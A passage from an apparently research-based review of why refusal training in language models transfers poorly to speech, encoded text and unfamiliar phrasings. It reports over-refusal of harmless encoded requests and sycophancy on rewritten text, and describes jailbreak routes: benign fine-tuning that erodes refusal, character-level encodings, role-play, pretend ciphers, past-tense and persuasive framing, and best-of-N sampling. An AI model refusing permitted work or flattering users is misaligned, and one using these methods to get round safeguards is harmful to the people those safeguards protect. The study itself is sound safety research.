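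All the speech was synthetic, and in the main tests it repeated the text prompts word for word. The model may convert such speech into something like an internal transcript and then process it as text. The effect was still 75% as large on 47 rephrased prompts, so shared wording doesn't fully explain it. The hesitations and background noise in human recordings might make any such conversion less reliable.

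The margin also describes only the first token, and changing it doesn't always change the written answer:

| Model | Margin before | Change | Estimated margin after | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 49% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 10% |

One possible reason for the difference is that DeSTA2.5 and Ultravox started with larger margins. Their estimated margins after ablation, which are the sums of the two previous columns, still favor refusal. These estimates are rough because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs, and they don't explain why Voxtral gave fewer harmful answers than Qwen2.5-Omni.

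### Fine-tuning on harmless recordings

Refusal that comes from text training may be fragile in speech. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three models on harmless spoken questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed. They kept the audio encoders fixed and trained only the language models. They then gave each model 520 harmful spoken requests and measured the share that it answered harmfully:

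| Model | Before training | After training on a random quarter of the questions | After training on the quarter closest to harmful speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 58.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 30.1% |

"Closest" here means nearest in the model's own audio representation, and the selected questions looked harmless. The worst result was 87.1%, for a Kimi-Audio model trained on questions whose transcripts were most similar in meaning to harmful prompts.

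The rate of harmful answers varied widely with the training data. Training Kimi-Audio on a random half of the questions lowered the rate to 2.9%, while training it on a random three-quarters raised it to 32.7%. Adding café noise to the recordings that had produced the 87.1% result brought the rate down to 1.0%. Refusal weakened in most conditions, but a developer couldn't use these numbers to predict how much another dataset would weaken it.

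Roh and colleagues also trained two of the models on transcripts instead of recordings, using the quarter of the questions closest in meaning to harmful prompts. In Audio Flamingo 3, training on recordings raised the rate of harmful answers to speech from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training on transcripts lowered it to 2.1%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, recordings raised the rate from 0.2% to 9.4% and transcripts raised it to 16.4%.

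Their explanation is that Audio Flamingo 3's projector places speech far from text, so training on text doesn't affect refusal of spoken requests. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output to the language model almost unchanged, and speech and text overlap in its representation space, so training on either can disturb refusal in both. If this is right, a small divergence between speech and text lets refusal carry over to speech but also lets text training damage it. Two models are too few to establish the pattern, even though both use the same underlying language model.

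Training didn't change the encoders, so their output for any recording was the same before and after. A probe or divergence estimate based on that output would give the same result for a model that refuses and one that no longer does. The change appeared in the later layers of the language model. At layer 26 of Audio Flamingo 3, the average score along the refusal direction fell from about 186 to 34 after training on the closest quarter of the recordings.

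Even this score can't be converted directly into a failure rate. In Qwen2.5-Omni it fell from about 310 to 37, yet the model gave harmful answers to only 9.4% of the requests. The direction is also uncertain for this model, because Roh and colleagues computed it by comparing prompts that the original model refused with prompts that it answered, and Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one of the 520.

They conclude that the models still recognize harm but no longer refuse, which would mean the link between recognition and refusal is broken. As evidence, they cite a test in which a system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests reduced harmful answers to below 1% on the same benchmark, even in badly affected models. However, the test included no harmless requests, so the models might have refused those too.

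### Adding a direction to restore refusal

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, argue that directions computed from speech can't be used to strengthen refusal, which seems to conflict with Foo and Lee's results. They used closely worded pairs of spoken requests, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. They then added different directions to the activations and measured the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully:

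| Direction added | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 15.6% |
| Harmless speech minus harmful speech | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Refused speech minus answered speech | 90.8% | 30.7% |
| Direction from a written refusal | 10.8% | 10.0% |

The direction from harmful to harmless speech is the reverse of the usual refusal direction. Adding it lowers the harmfulness score, so the threshold model predicts the increase in harmful answers. This agrees with Foo and Lee, who added the direction from harmless to harmful and raised the refusal margin of harmless speech by 7.24. The effect of adding the direction from answered to refused speech is harder to explain, because it should have increased refusal. That direction came from only 100 harmful prompts, divided by whether the model answered or refused, so one of the groups may have been small.

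Lin and colleagues found the successful direction by comparing activations for the same harmful recording with and without a typed refusal sentence. To reduce over-refusal, they then removed the part of the direction that lay along the ten main ways harmless speech varied. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from 40 to 60 percentage points in Qwen2-Audio and from 23 to 78 in Kimi-Audio. A direction derived from text can thus improve refusal of harmful spoken requests without making the model refuse everything.

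### When the risk is in the voice

Refusal learned from text is much less useful when the words are harmless and only the sound reveals the risk. In one test by Wang, Liu and colleagues, a child asks how to use a power drill. The model should suggest adult supervision, while an adult asking the same question should get ordinary instructions. A representation that keeps only the words would be the same for both speakers, so this is conditional shift.

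Even when the researchers reminded the models that the speaker's voice and the background might matter, Gemini 3 Pro took the child's voice into account in only 39.5% of its replies, and Qwen3-Omni in 0.5%. Human listeners identified the child's voice in 98.5% of the clips they checked. When the transcript stated that the speaker was a child, the best text model responded appropriately 92.5% of the time.

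A model can sometimes detect a sound but not act on it. When asked directly, GPT-4o-Audio detected people talking in the background in 57.5% of recordings. But when a user raised a sensitive subject with others within earshot, it gave a warning or held back its answer only 8.3% of the time.

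## Encoded text: when capability transfers and refusal does not

A model can usually understand a spoken request about as well as a typed one, but it may not be able to read encoded text at all. Wei and colleagues' clearest example of mismatched generalization used encoded text. To test their explanation, researchers have to measure both how well a model reads encoded text and how often it refuses, but earlier studies of encoded requests mostly counted harmful answers.

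### Measuring accuracy and harmful compliance together

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, measured both capability and refusal. They rewrote prompts with simple substitutions that keep the meaning and that anyone who knows the rule can reverse. They avoided puzzles and real encryption so that a failure would reflect the text's unfamiliar form, not the difficulty of decoding it.

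Unmodified versions of Llama3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini got none of the rewritten test questions right, so the researchers first adapted each model to the rewriting by fine-tuning it or putting examples in its prompt. They then tested it on plain and rewritten versions of the same items. They measured accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and GSM8K (math word problems). To measure harmful compliance, they used 100 harmful requests and converted the replies back into English. They counted a reply only if two AI judges both rated it as clearly harmful, so garbled replies didn't count.

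In the table, the accuracy gap is the difference between a model's scores on plain and rewritten questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Adaptation examples | Accuracy gap (MMLU / ARC / GSM8K) | Harmful compliance, plain → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10% harmful | 9.7 / 1.0 / 5.0 | 13.3% → 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% harmful | 7.3 / 0.0 / 2.0 | 2.3% → 43.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10% harmful | Largest on MMLU | 0% → 12.0% |
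| Llama3-8B | All harmless | 0.6 / 3.0 / 2.7 | 1.7% → 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | All harmless | 6 / 2 / 1 | 1% → 11% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | All harmless | 31 / 5 / 5 | 0% → 28% |

The first three rows combine the effect of the rewriting with the effect of seeing harmful examples. Llama3-8B gives cleaner evidence because it first learned the rewriting from harmless text alone, and its harmful compliance still reached 40.3%. Adding harmful examples raised the rate to as much as 79.7%. The rate in plain English never exceeded 5.3%.

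The ranking of Gemini and Claude reverses when the harmful examples are left out of the prompt. Claude was more compliant without them, perhaps because they made it more cautious. These figures therefore don't show which model is generally safer on encoded text.

The accuracy gaps for GPT-4.1 mini are small partly because fine-tuning made the model worse at plain questions, lowering its MMLU score in plain English from 79.3% to 62.7%. Fine-tuning also raised harmful compliance in plain English from 0% to 13.3%. Both changes are much smaller than the jump to 74.3% on rewritten requests.

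Harmful requests ask for open-ended help, unlike exam questions, so Li and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for each one. For example, they replaced an article on trafficking endangered species with one on protecting them. In the four models they tested, the share of harmless requests fulfilled fell by no more than 4.4 percentage points after rewriting. For GPT-4.1 mini, it fell from 99.0% to 98.3%. Refusals counted as failures, so these models hadn't become much more likely to refuse harmless requests either.

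The rate of harmful compliance also understates how far refusal fell. In one run of the Llama model that learned from harmless text, 41% of replies to rewritten harmful requests were compliant, 10% were refusals and 49% were unclear. Gemini refused 42% in a comparable breakdown, and Claude refused about 85%.

A sample of 100 prompts is enough to establish a rise of 60 points, but not to estimate a low rate precisely. Claude's 12%, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 20%. Expanding the test to 300 prompts changed the results for three models by less than five points, although the extra prompts were reworded versions of the first 100. The effect also appeared in a large model, Llama3-70B, where harmful compliance rose from 2% to 63%, with accuracy gaps of at most 3 points.

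All the rewritings made character-level changes to the text, so the results may not apply to more natural changes such as slang or dialect. The effect was also much smaller in three-turn conversations, where the Llama model adapted on harmless data rose only from 12.7% to 15.3%.

### Two transfers to predict

A model can't give useful help with a request that it can't read. For harmful requests on a given channel:

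harmful compliance = (share the model understands) × (share of those it answers harmfully)

Capability determines the first factor, and refusal has a large effect on the second. The unmodified Llama3-8B had 0% harmful compliance on rewritten text because the first factor was close to zero. As encodings get further from ordinary text, the first factor may fall while the second rises, so harmful compliance can be highest somewhere in between. Some invented numbers show the pattern:

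| Text | Understood | Answered harmfully if understood | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Slightly unusual | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Very unusual | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Almost unreadable | 5% | 95% | 5% |

A forecast based only on distance would rate the last row as the most dangerous. A tester who saw only the last column would think that refusal worked nearly as well in that row as in plain text, when it had almost disappeared.

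The domain adaptation bound has no term for capability. Llama3-8B received the same rewritten requests before and after it learned to read them, so the divergence between plain and rewritten text didn't change. Neither did λ, as long as H is the set of all functions the network can compute. Yet harmful compliance rose from 0% to 40.3%. The theorem still holds because gibberish and useful harmful answers count equally as errors, even though useful harmful answers have far worse consequences.

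Models also differ in which encodings they can decode. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models released in 2024 to decode ordinary text that had been encoded. On one well-known cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 out of 1 and Mistral Large scored 0.07. No model could decode strong encryption. Maskey and colleagues concluded that models can decode only the methods that appear in their pretraining data.

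Models can also learn part of a new encoding from examples in a prompt. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the words in product reviews and asked models whether each review was positive. In one version, each word always had the same replacement, so a model could in principle work out the rule. In the other, the replacements were random. After 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B was right 72.3% of the time with consistent replacements and 64.7% with random ones. The advantage was smaller on some other tasks, and sometimes absent. Developers therefore can't list every encoding a model will be able to read, because users can teach it new ones.

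The distinction between the two kinds of transfer predates today's chat models. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) separated robust capabilities from robust alignment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) described a game-playing agent that could still get through new levels but no longer tried to collect the coin it had learned to collect in training. Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a failure counts only if the model could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. By that standard, an unmodified model that responds to encoded text with gibberish has a capability failure, while the adapted Llama has a refusal failure.

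Safe behavior may also be inherently harder to generalize. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher on tasks that included flying a simulated quadcopter. They copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's behavior transferred much less well to new tasks.

### Damaged encodings

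If harmful compliance depends on being able to read the request, making the encoding harder to read should eventually reduce it. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting characters in the rewritten text. Each cell gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, followed by harmful compliance:

| Noise level | Deletions | Replacements | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
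| 5% | 59.7% / 64.3% | 57.7% / 64.0% | 59.7% / 65.7% |
| 15% | 14.0% / 52.0% | 28.0% / 36.7% | 14.3% / 58.0% |
| 30% | 0.7% / 5.7% | 3.0% / 6.7% | 1.0% / 45.0% |
| 40% | 0.0% / 0.7% | 0.7% / 0.7% | 0.7% / 36.0% |

Accuracy can fall below chance because an answer counted only if the model had first restated the question correctly in English. With deletions and replacements, harmful compliance eventually disappears along with accuracy, as the two-factor formula predicts, but it starts to fall later. At 15% deletions, the model gets few exam questions right but still answers about half of the harmful requests.

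Insertions are the exception. At 30%, accuracy is close to zero, but harmful compliance is still 45%. To check that the judges weren't mistaking gibberish for harmful answers, people read the replies to 100 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. They judged the replies at least partly relevant for 44% of the harmful requests and 40% of the harmless ones.

The model could still get the gist of many requests because inserted characters leave the original ones in place and in order, whereas deletions and replacements destroy them. Recognizing that someone wants an article on a certain subject also takes less precision than solving a math problem. Insertions are consistent with the idea that harm requires capability, but they show that exam accuracy can badly underestimate the relevant capability. A better measure is how often the model can follow harmless requests of the same kind.

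### Refusals in plain text and in rewritten form

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data are harmless, as it did in the audio models, so adaptation might simply have damaged Llama's safety training. The low rate of harmful compliance in plain English argues against this. Li and colleagues tested it more directly by adding refusals to the adaptation data, in either plain or rewritten form:

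| Refusals added | Harmful compliance, plain | Harmful compliance, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| In plain text | 1.7% | 38.3% |
| In rewritten form | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Training on refusal examples in plain text had almost no effect on how the model responded to rewritten requests. Training on the same examples in rewritten form removed about four-fifths of the harmful compliance, so the difference must come from the form of the examples. Accuracy on the three tests stayed about the same after the rewritten examples, though those tests don't measure over-refusal.

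If a developer knows which channel people will use, the most dependable option is therefore to include refusals in that channel in the training data. This is practical for Swahili or speech but much harder for encodings, because there are so many and a model can learn new ones from its prompt. The experiment also doesn't show whether refusals in one encoding would help with another.

Another approach is to have the model restate the request in a form it already refuses. In the main tests, the models restated harmless questions in English before answering but answered harmful requests directly. When they had to restate harmful requests in English too, harmful compliance fell from 40.3% to 14.3% in Llama3-8B and from 49.3% to 20.7% in Gemma-7B, not far above Gemma-7B's rate in plain English. Training a model to reason about requests might work the same way.

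This difference in format affects the size of the gap between accuracy and harmful compliance but doesn't explain why the gap exists. When neither kind of request had to be written out in English, harmful compliance was still 41.3% in Llama and 48.7% in Gemma, while accuracy on rewritten questions rose.

### How well the model recognizes encoded harm

Llama3-8B's activations appear to partly distinguish harmful from harmless requests even after the requests are rewritten. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activations from harmful and harmless requests in plain English, then applied them unchanged to rewritten requests. In layers 16 to 20, the AUC was about 0.99 for plain text and 0.80 for rewritten text. In the first eight layers, the classifiers did no better than chance on rewritten text.

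In the threshold model, these values put harmful and harmless requests about 3.3 standard deviations apart in plain text but only 1.2 apart in rewritten text. Refusing 90% of harmful rewritten requests would therefore mean refusing about 54% of harmless ones. Changing the threshold on this score often helped with low-resource languages, but it would help little with rewritten text.

As with other channels, a new direction might separate the classes better. But *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of separate safety classifiers, warns against fitting a classifier to encoded prompts for this purpose. Such a classifier could separate the two sets of prompts by any difference between them, even if the model hadn't decoded the text, so it makes sense to report results for classifiers trained on each kind of text.

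Li and colleagues then replaced some of the model's activations for a rewritten harmful request with those for the same request in plain English. Harmful compliance fell from 52% to 2% in the model adapted on harmless data, and from 68% to 8% in one also trained on harmful examples. The rest of the network could evidently still refuse while processing rewritten text if it received a clear enough signal. This suggests weak recognition of harm in rewritten text more than a broken link between recognition and refusal. However, the replaced activations also carry the meaning of the request in plain English, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a harm signal.

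It is also unclear how the model reads the text. When the researchers switched off the changes that fine-tuning had made to the first eight layers, the share of questions the model decoded correctly fell from 85.3% to 2.3%. Switching off the changes in later layers left most of the decoding intact but greatly reduced accuracy. The model may translate the text in its early layers and then process it much as it would English, or it may have learned a shallower mapping that works for many tasks without fully engaging refusal. The experiments cover only one fine-tuned model, and models that learn an encoding from examples in the prompt may work differently.

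### Sycophancy and stereotypes

Sycophancy and bias also got worse on rewritten text. Sycophancy here means choosing the answer the user favors over the one the test marks as correct. The bias test measures how often the model picks the person who fits a stereotype when a description of two people doesn't give enough information to answer a question about them.

| Model | Sycophantic answers | Stereotyped answers |
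|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% → 68.7% | 2.0% → 15.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.0% → 70.3% | 7.3% → 28.7% |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the gap affects alignment in general, not just refusal. That may be right, but loss of ability could explain some of the results. A model that doesn't notice that a question gives too little information might guess, and a random guess between two people would match the stereotype half the time. A model that is less sure of the facts might also rely more on what the user says. Neither explanation works as well for harmful compliance, because misreading a request doesn't normally produce a useful answer to it.

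### Refusing encoded text of every kind

By contrast, newer commercial models rarely complied. With the same kind of examples in its prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant complied with 1% of the rewritten harmful requests. In 70% of cases, it dropped the encoding and refused in plain English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 declined to answer the encoded prompts at all. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes in the provider's filtering, which outsiders can't distinguish from the model's own behavior. Whether the filter or the model is responsible, refusing all encoded text doesn't show that the model can recognize harm in it.

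Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured this opposite error. They gave four open models harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects, in plain text and with the letters replaced by look-alike characters. Unlike the models in the previous experiments, these had no special adaptation to the encoding. Each cell gives the refusal rate for harmful requests, then for harmless ones:

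| Model | Plain text | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% / 10% | 99% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% / 11% | 91% / 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% / 16% | 93% / 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% / 1% | 91% / 63% |

Every model became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when the text was encoded. Llama's d′ fell from 2.7 to 0, while Qwen's fell only from 2.6 to 1.9. On a test with only harmful prompts, all four models would look about equally safe on encoded text, and Mistral would appear to have improved enormously.

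An instruction saying that a request is encoded can itself make a model refuse. Tests like this usually put the encoded request inside such an instruction. When Zhang and colleagues kept the instruction but left the request in plain text, Llama still refused 83% of harmless requests, so it was reacting mostly to the instruction. Qwen refused only 12%, and its over-refusal rose only when the characters changed too. The result also depended on the encoding. With a different set of characters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

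Two closely related Llama models failed in opposite ways. The one trained to work with rewritten text answered many harmful requests, and the one without that training refused nearly everything. The encodings differed, but both were far from ordinary English, so we couldn't have predicted which error a model would make from that distance alone.

Tülu's developers released a version of the model after each of three training stages, so Zhang and colleagues could see how the problem changed. Between the first stage and the last, the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in encoded text. Both improved by about the same amount, so encoded text remained about 35 points behind. Refusal of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94% over the same stages, so a test without harmless requests would not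 have shown the improvement and might even have suggested a slight decline in safety.

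## How the training method affects transfer

The domain adaptation bound assumes a fixed model representation, but training changes that representation. Two developers could start with the same pretrained model and harmful prompts and still produce models whose refusals transfer very differently. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* tests this by training models on short refusals and on refusals that follow several steps of reasoning. It also uses the bound to explain why the short refusals transfer badly.

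### Short refusals and unfamiliar wording

The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 models on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 30,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers, all written by GPT-4o. They then tested the models on ordinary harmful prompts and on four less familiar forms: role-play, a pretend cipher, the past tense and persuasive cover stories. All of these are in English text, including the cipher prompts, which only tell the model that it is talking in code. The results therefore concern new wording rather than a new input channel.

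The table gives failure rates for the model with 8 billion parameters, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. For "one answer", the researchers generated a single answer with random sampling turned off. For "best of 64", they sampled 64 answers and counted a failure only if all of them were unsafe.

| Harmful prompts | Short refusals, one answer | Short refusals, best of 64 | Reasoning, one answer |
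|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Role-play | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Pretended cipher | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasive | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

More data of the same kind did not reliably improve transfer, and target error can evidently rise even when source error falls. An earlier model, trained on 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless prompts, failed on 7.5% of ordinary harmful prompts. The larger dataset cut that to 3.5% and reduced past-tense failures from 66% to 50%, but role-play failures rose from 31.5% to 45.5%.

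### What 128 answers per prompt can show

When the researchers sampled up to 128 answers per prompt, the failure rate on unfamiliar forms fell by 60% on average. They conclude that the models have enough safety knowledge to handle these prompts, but that refusal training doesn't consistently bring it out.

The scoring rule is very lenient, though. If each answer is safe with probability p, independently of the others, then:

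failure rate = (1 − p)^N

With p = 2% and N = 128, the failure rate is 7.5%, so a model that gave harmful answers 98% of the time would seem to handle 92.5% of prompts safely.

A model can also give a safe answer without recognizing harm. Llama Guard labels each answer safe or unsafe, so a garbled answer or a chance refusal could pass. The researchers didn't compare refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, which would have helped distinguish chance refusals from latent knowledge. A model that refused 2% of all requests at random would refuse at least one of 128 tries on 92.5% of prompts, harmful or harmless, whereas a model with latent knowledge should refuse harmful prompts much more often than harmless ones.

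Persuasive prompts differed a lot in how likely they were to get a safe answer. With eight answers per prompt, the model gave no safe answer to 64% of them. If every prompt had the same chance of a safe answer, this failure rate would have fallen to 0.64^8, or about 3%, with 64 answers. It fell only to 32%, or 16 of the 50 prompts. Sampling didn't reveal any knowledge the model may have had about those 16 requests.

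Best-of-N sampling is better evidence of what further training might achieve than of how safe a model is in use. A user who wants a harmful answer needs only one, and a model that gives one 10% of the time has a 90% chance of giving at least one in 22 tries.

### Evidence for a large divergence

To apply the bound, the researchers take the error to be the failure rate on harmful prompts. This leaves out over-refusal, and it makes the argument nearly circular. If every prompt in both distributions is harmful, a rule that always refuses makes no errors, so λ is zero for any class that contains that rule. Suppose that the class also contains the model's own refusal rule, and count every safe answer as a refusal. For persuasive prompts, the bound is then:

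92% ≤ 3.5% + ½ d_HΔH

Half the divergence must be at least 88.5%. We infer this large divergence from the failures, so it can't also explain them. Explaining them requires measuring the representations separately.

The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to plot the activations at layer 22 and three other layers in two dimensions. In the model trained on short refusals, unfamiliar harmful prompts lay apart from ordinary harmful ones and were mixed with harmless ones.

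The gap between familiar and unfamiliar harmful prompts is probably real, because a two-dimensional projection can hide a separation but can't create one. Any line that divides two groups in the plot corresponds to a linear rule on the full activations. But the gap may be a shift that doesn't change the harmfulness score. The mixing of unfamiliar harmful prompts with harmless ones would explain the failures much better, although the evidence for it is weaker, since the two groups could still separate along a direction that the plot leaves out. An AUC for the harmfulness score on each form of prompt would have settled this, but the paper estimates neither an AUC nor a divergence.

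The plots for two other training methods show all the harmful prompts close together and apart from the harmless ones. One method, representation rerouting, disrupts the activations that lead to harmful answers. The other, latent adversarial training, teaches the model to stay safe while its activations are pushed toward harm. Refusal transferred well in both models, which fits the researchers' account. But both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model that failed on only 2% of role-play prompts and 32% of persuasive ones before either method was applied. The model trained on short refusals started from a pretrained model with no safety training, so differences between the plots may come from the starting models as well as the training methods.

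### Training a model to reason before it answers

The alternative in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* has four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives each harmful prompt along with guidelines for analyzing it, such as working in steps and considering several approaches.
2. It writes out its reasoning and then a final answer.
3. One model checks that the reasoning follows the guidelines, and another checks that the answer is a refusal. The researchers discard examples that fail either check.
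4. They remove the guidelines from the prompt and fine-tune the smaller model to produce both the reasoning and the answer.

Across the four unfamiliar forms, the average failure rate fell from 61% with short refusals to 16% with reasoning in the 8B model, and from 69% to 15% in a 70B model. In the 8B model, one answer after reasoning was at least as safe as the best of 64 short-refusal answers on every form except persuasive prompts. Average scores on coding, mathematics and tool use rose slightly.

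This doesn't prove that reasoning draws out knowledge the student already had, because the training examples also contain GPT-4o's analysis of each request, which the student could have learned. The choice of teacher also mattered. When a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model wrote the reasoning, the student failed on 18% of ordinary harmful prompts and 80% of persuasive ones. On ordinary prompts, it did worse than the model trained on short refusals.

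The guidelines also mattered. In an earlier version of the paper, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025), Wang, Qin and colleagues predicted that guidelines about historical context and the user's intent would help with past-tense and persuasive prompts. They did in the published version, where they lowered past-tense failures from 17% to 12% and persuasive ones from 44% to 30% with GPT-4o as the teacher, and helped the DeepSeek student even more. But the researchers already knew which forms caused trouble, an advantage a developer facing an untested channel wouldn't have.

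A model's reasoning can also reach the right conclusion without affecting its answer. In a smaller experiment, training on reasoning alone cut failures on the pretended cipher from 50% to 2.5% but barely changed those on role-play (31.5% to 30%). Adding a step in which the model scores its own reasoning for safety reduced role-play failures to 11%. In one of the remaining failures, the model gave its reasoning a safety score of 0 and then wrote the harmful answer. Requiring the model to base its answer on the score reduced role-play failures to 4.5%.

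Representation rerouting and latent adversarial training, which change the activations directly, transferred even better to the hardest prompts. The original chat model failed on 32% of persuasive prompts. Training it to reason reduced failures to 26%, while representation rerouting reduced them to 4% and latent adversarial training to 2%. The ranking is less clear when over-refusal is counted. On XSTest, a test of over-refusal where higher is better, the original model scored 95%, the reasoning model 92% and the latent adversarial training model 80%. The representation rerouting model scored 99%, but its training data included the test. The paper gives no XSTest score for the model trained on short refusals.

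### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI had already used a similar method for its o-series reasoning models, described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). It first trained a model to be helpful, without safety data. It then put the relevant part of its written safety policy in the prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and trained the model on them with the policy removed. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the policy.

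The announcement's main example is an encoded request. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the text, worked out what the user wanted, compared it with the policy and refused. This suggests how reasoning could help on a new channel. Once the model has written the request out in English, its later layers process something close to the source. Let q be the share of harmful requests that the model restates correctly, a the rate of harmful compliance for those, and b the rate for the rest:

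harmful compliance = q·a + (1 − q)·b

With q = 90%, a = 2% and b = 40%, the result is 5.8%. Refusal would then depend mainly on whether the model can read the channel. The restatement experiments on encoded text, described earlier, are consistent with this. Restating wouldn't help when the risk is in a speaker's voice, unless the model also wrote down what it heard.

One example can't establish that refusal transfers, especially as o1's safety training may have included encoded requests. OpenAI reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", but its announcement gives no failure rates for encoded or non-English prompts left out of safety training. OpenAI also reports that o1 resisted more attacks than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless prompts, so it didn't improve just by refusing more often. However, the two models differ in much more than their safety training.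 The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also notes in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had essentially designed the test attacks against models without o1's safety training.

The language of the reasoning may matter too. In a small experiment with one 1.5-billion-parameter model and five languages, BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* found better transfer when the reasoning in the training data was translated along with the prompts. Training a model on only a reasoning model's refusals can even make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* fine-tuned three models on multilingual refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, and harmful answers became more common in all three, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing the more nuanced refusals from the data reduced or reversed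 this increase.

### What remains of the original model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested how well this kind of training works when a stronger teacher model supplies the reasoning. They paired seven teachers with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students weren't reliably safer. Weak teachers also reduced their students' general ability. The largest student lost about half of its ability-test score after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

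They sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that many prompts that had produced a harmful answer on a single try produced safe ones more than half the time. Requiring safe answers more than half the time is a much stricter test than requiring one in 128, because a model with a 2% chance of answering safely would almost never pass it. The result is therefore better evidence that the students can often handle these prompts, but inconsistently.

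Pathmanathan and Huang then ran each prompt and answer through the student and through the same model before safety training, and compared the activations at the last token. The two models' activations were more alike for unsafe answers than for safe ones. On this account, the student fails when training didn't move it far enough from its old behavior.

They used the finding to pick, from the eight answers, the one whose activations were least like the original model's. With activations taken from a fixed layer, this reduced the rate of harmful answers by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% in models also trained with reinforcement learning. Picking the answer with the highest self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence, made harmful answers more common on all three benchmarks.

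The similarity may be more a symptom than a cause, since any answer in the newly learned style would look unlike the original model. The method also lowered scores by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a knowledge test, and the experiments didn't test for over-refusal. For a new channel, a useful measurement based on this idea would be how much safety training changed the model's activations there compared with English. This needs no harm labels, but nobody has shown that it predicts refusal in Swahili or speech.

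### Why safe behavior may be harder to generalize

Better examples might not be enough if safe behavior is a more complicated thing to learn. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* argues this for agents, which take actions instead of just answering. Its theory concerns a simple control problem:

x_(t+1) = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t

reward at time t = −(x_tᵀ Q x_t + u_tᵀ R u_t)

The state of the system is x (such as how far a vehicle is from where it should be), the agent's action is u, and w is a disturbance such as wind. The matrix Q defines the task by setting the penalty for each kind of deviation, and R sets the penalty for acting. The best action is a matrix K(Q) times the current state, so generalizing to a new task means finding the right K for a new Q.

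The unsafe teacher uses the K that gives the highest average reward under random disturbances. The safe teacher uses the K that gives the highest reward under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. The researchers compare how quickly each K changes from task to task, using the Lipschitz constant:

L = max over pairs of tasks of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

Under technical conditions, L can provably be arbitrarily larger for the safe teacher than for the unsafe one. Suppose a new task is 0.1 away from one in the training data. With L = 2, the right K for the new task is at most 0.2 from the K for the training task. With L = 50, it could be 5 away, so knowing the first K may not help much in predicting the second. This is a worst case. A function can have a large L because of one steep region and be easy to learn everywhere else.

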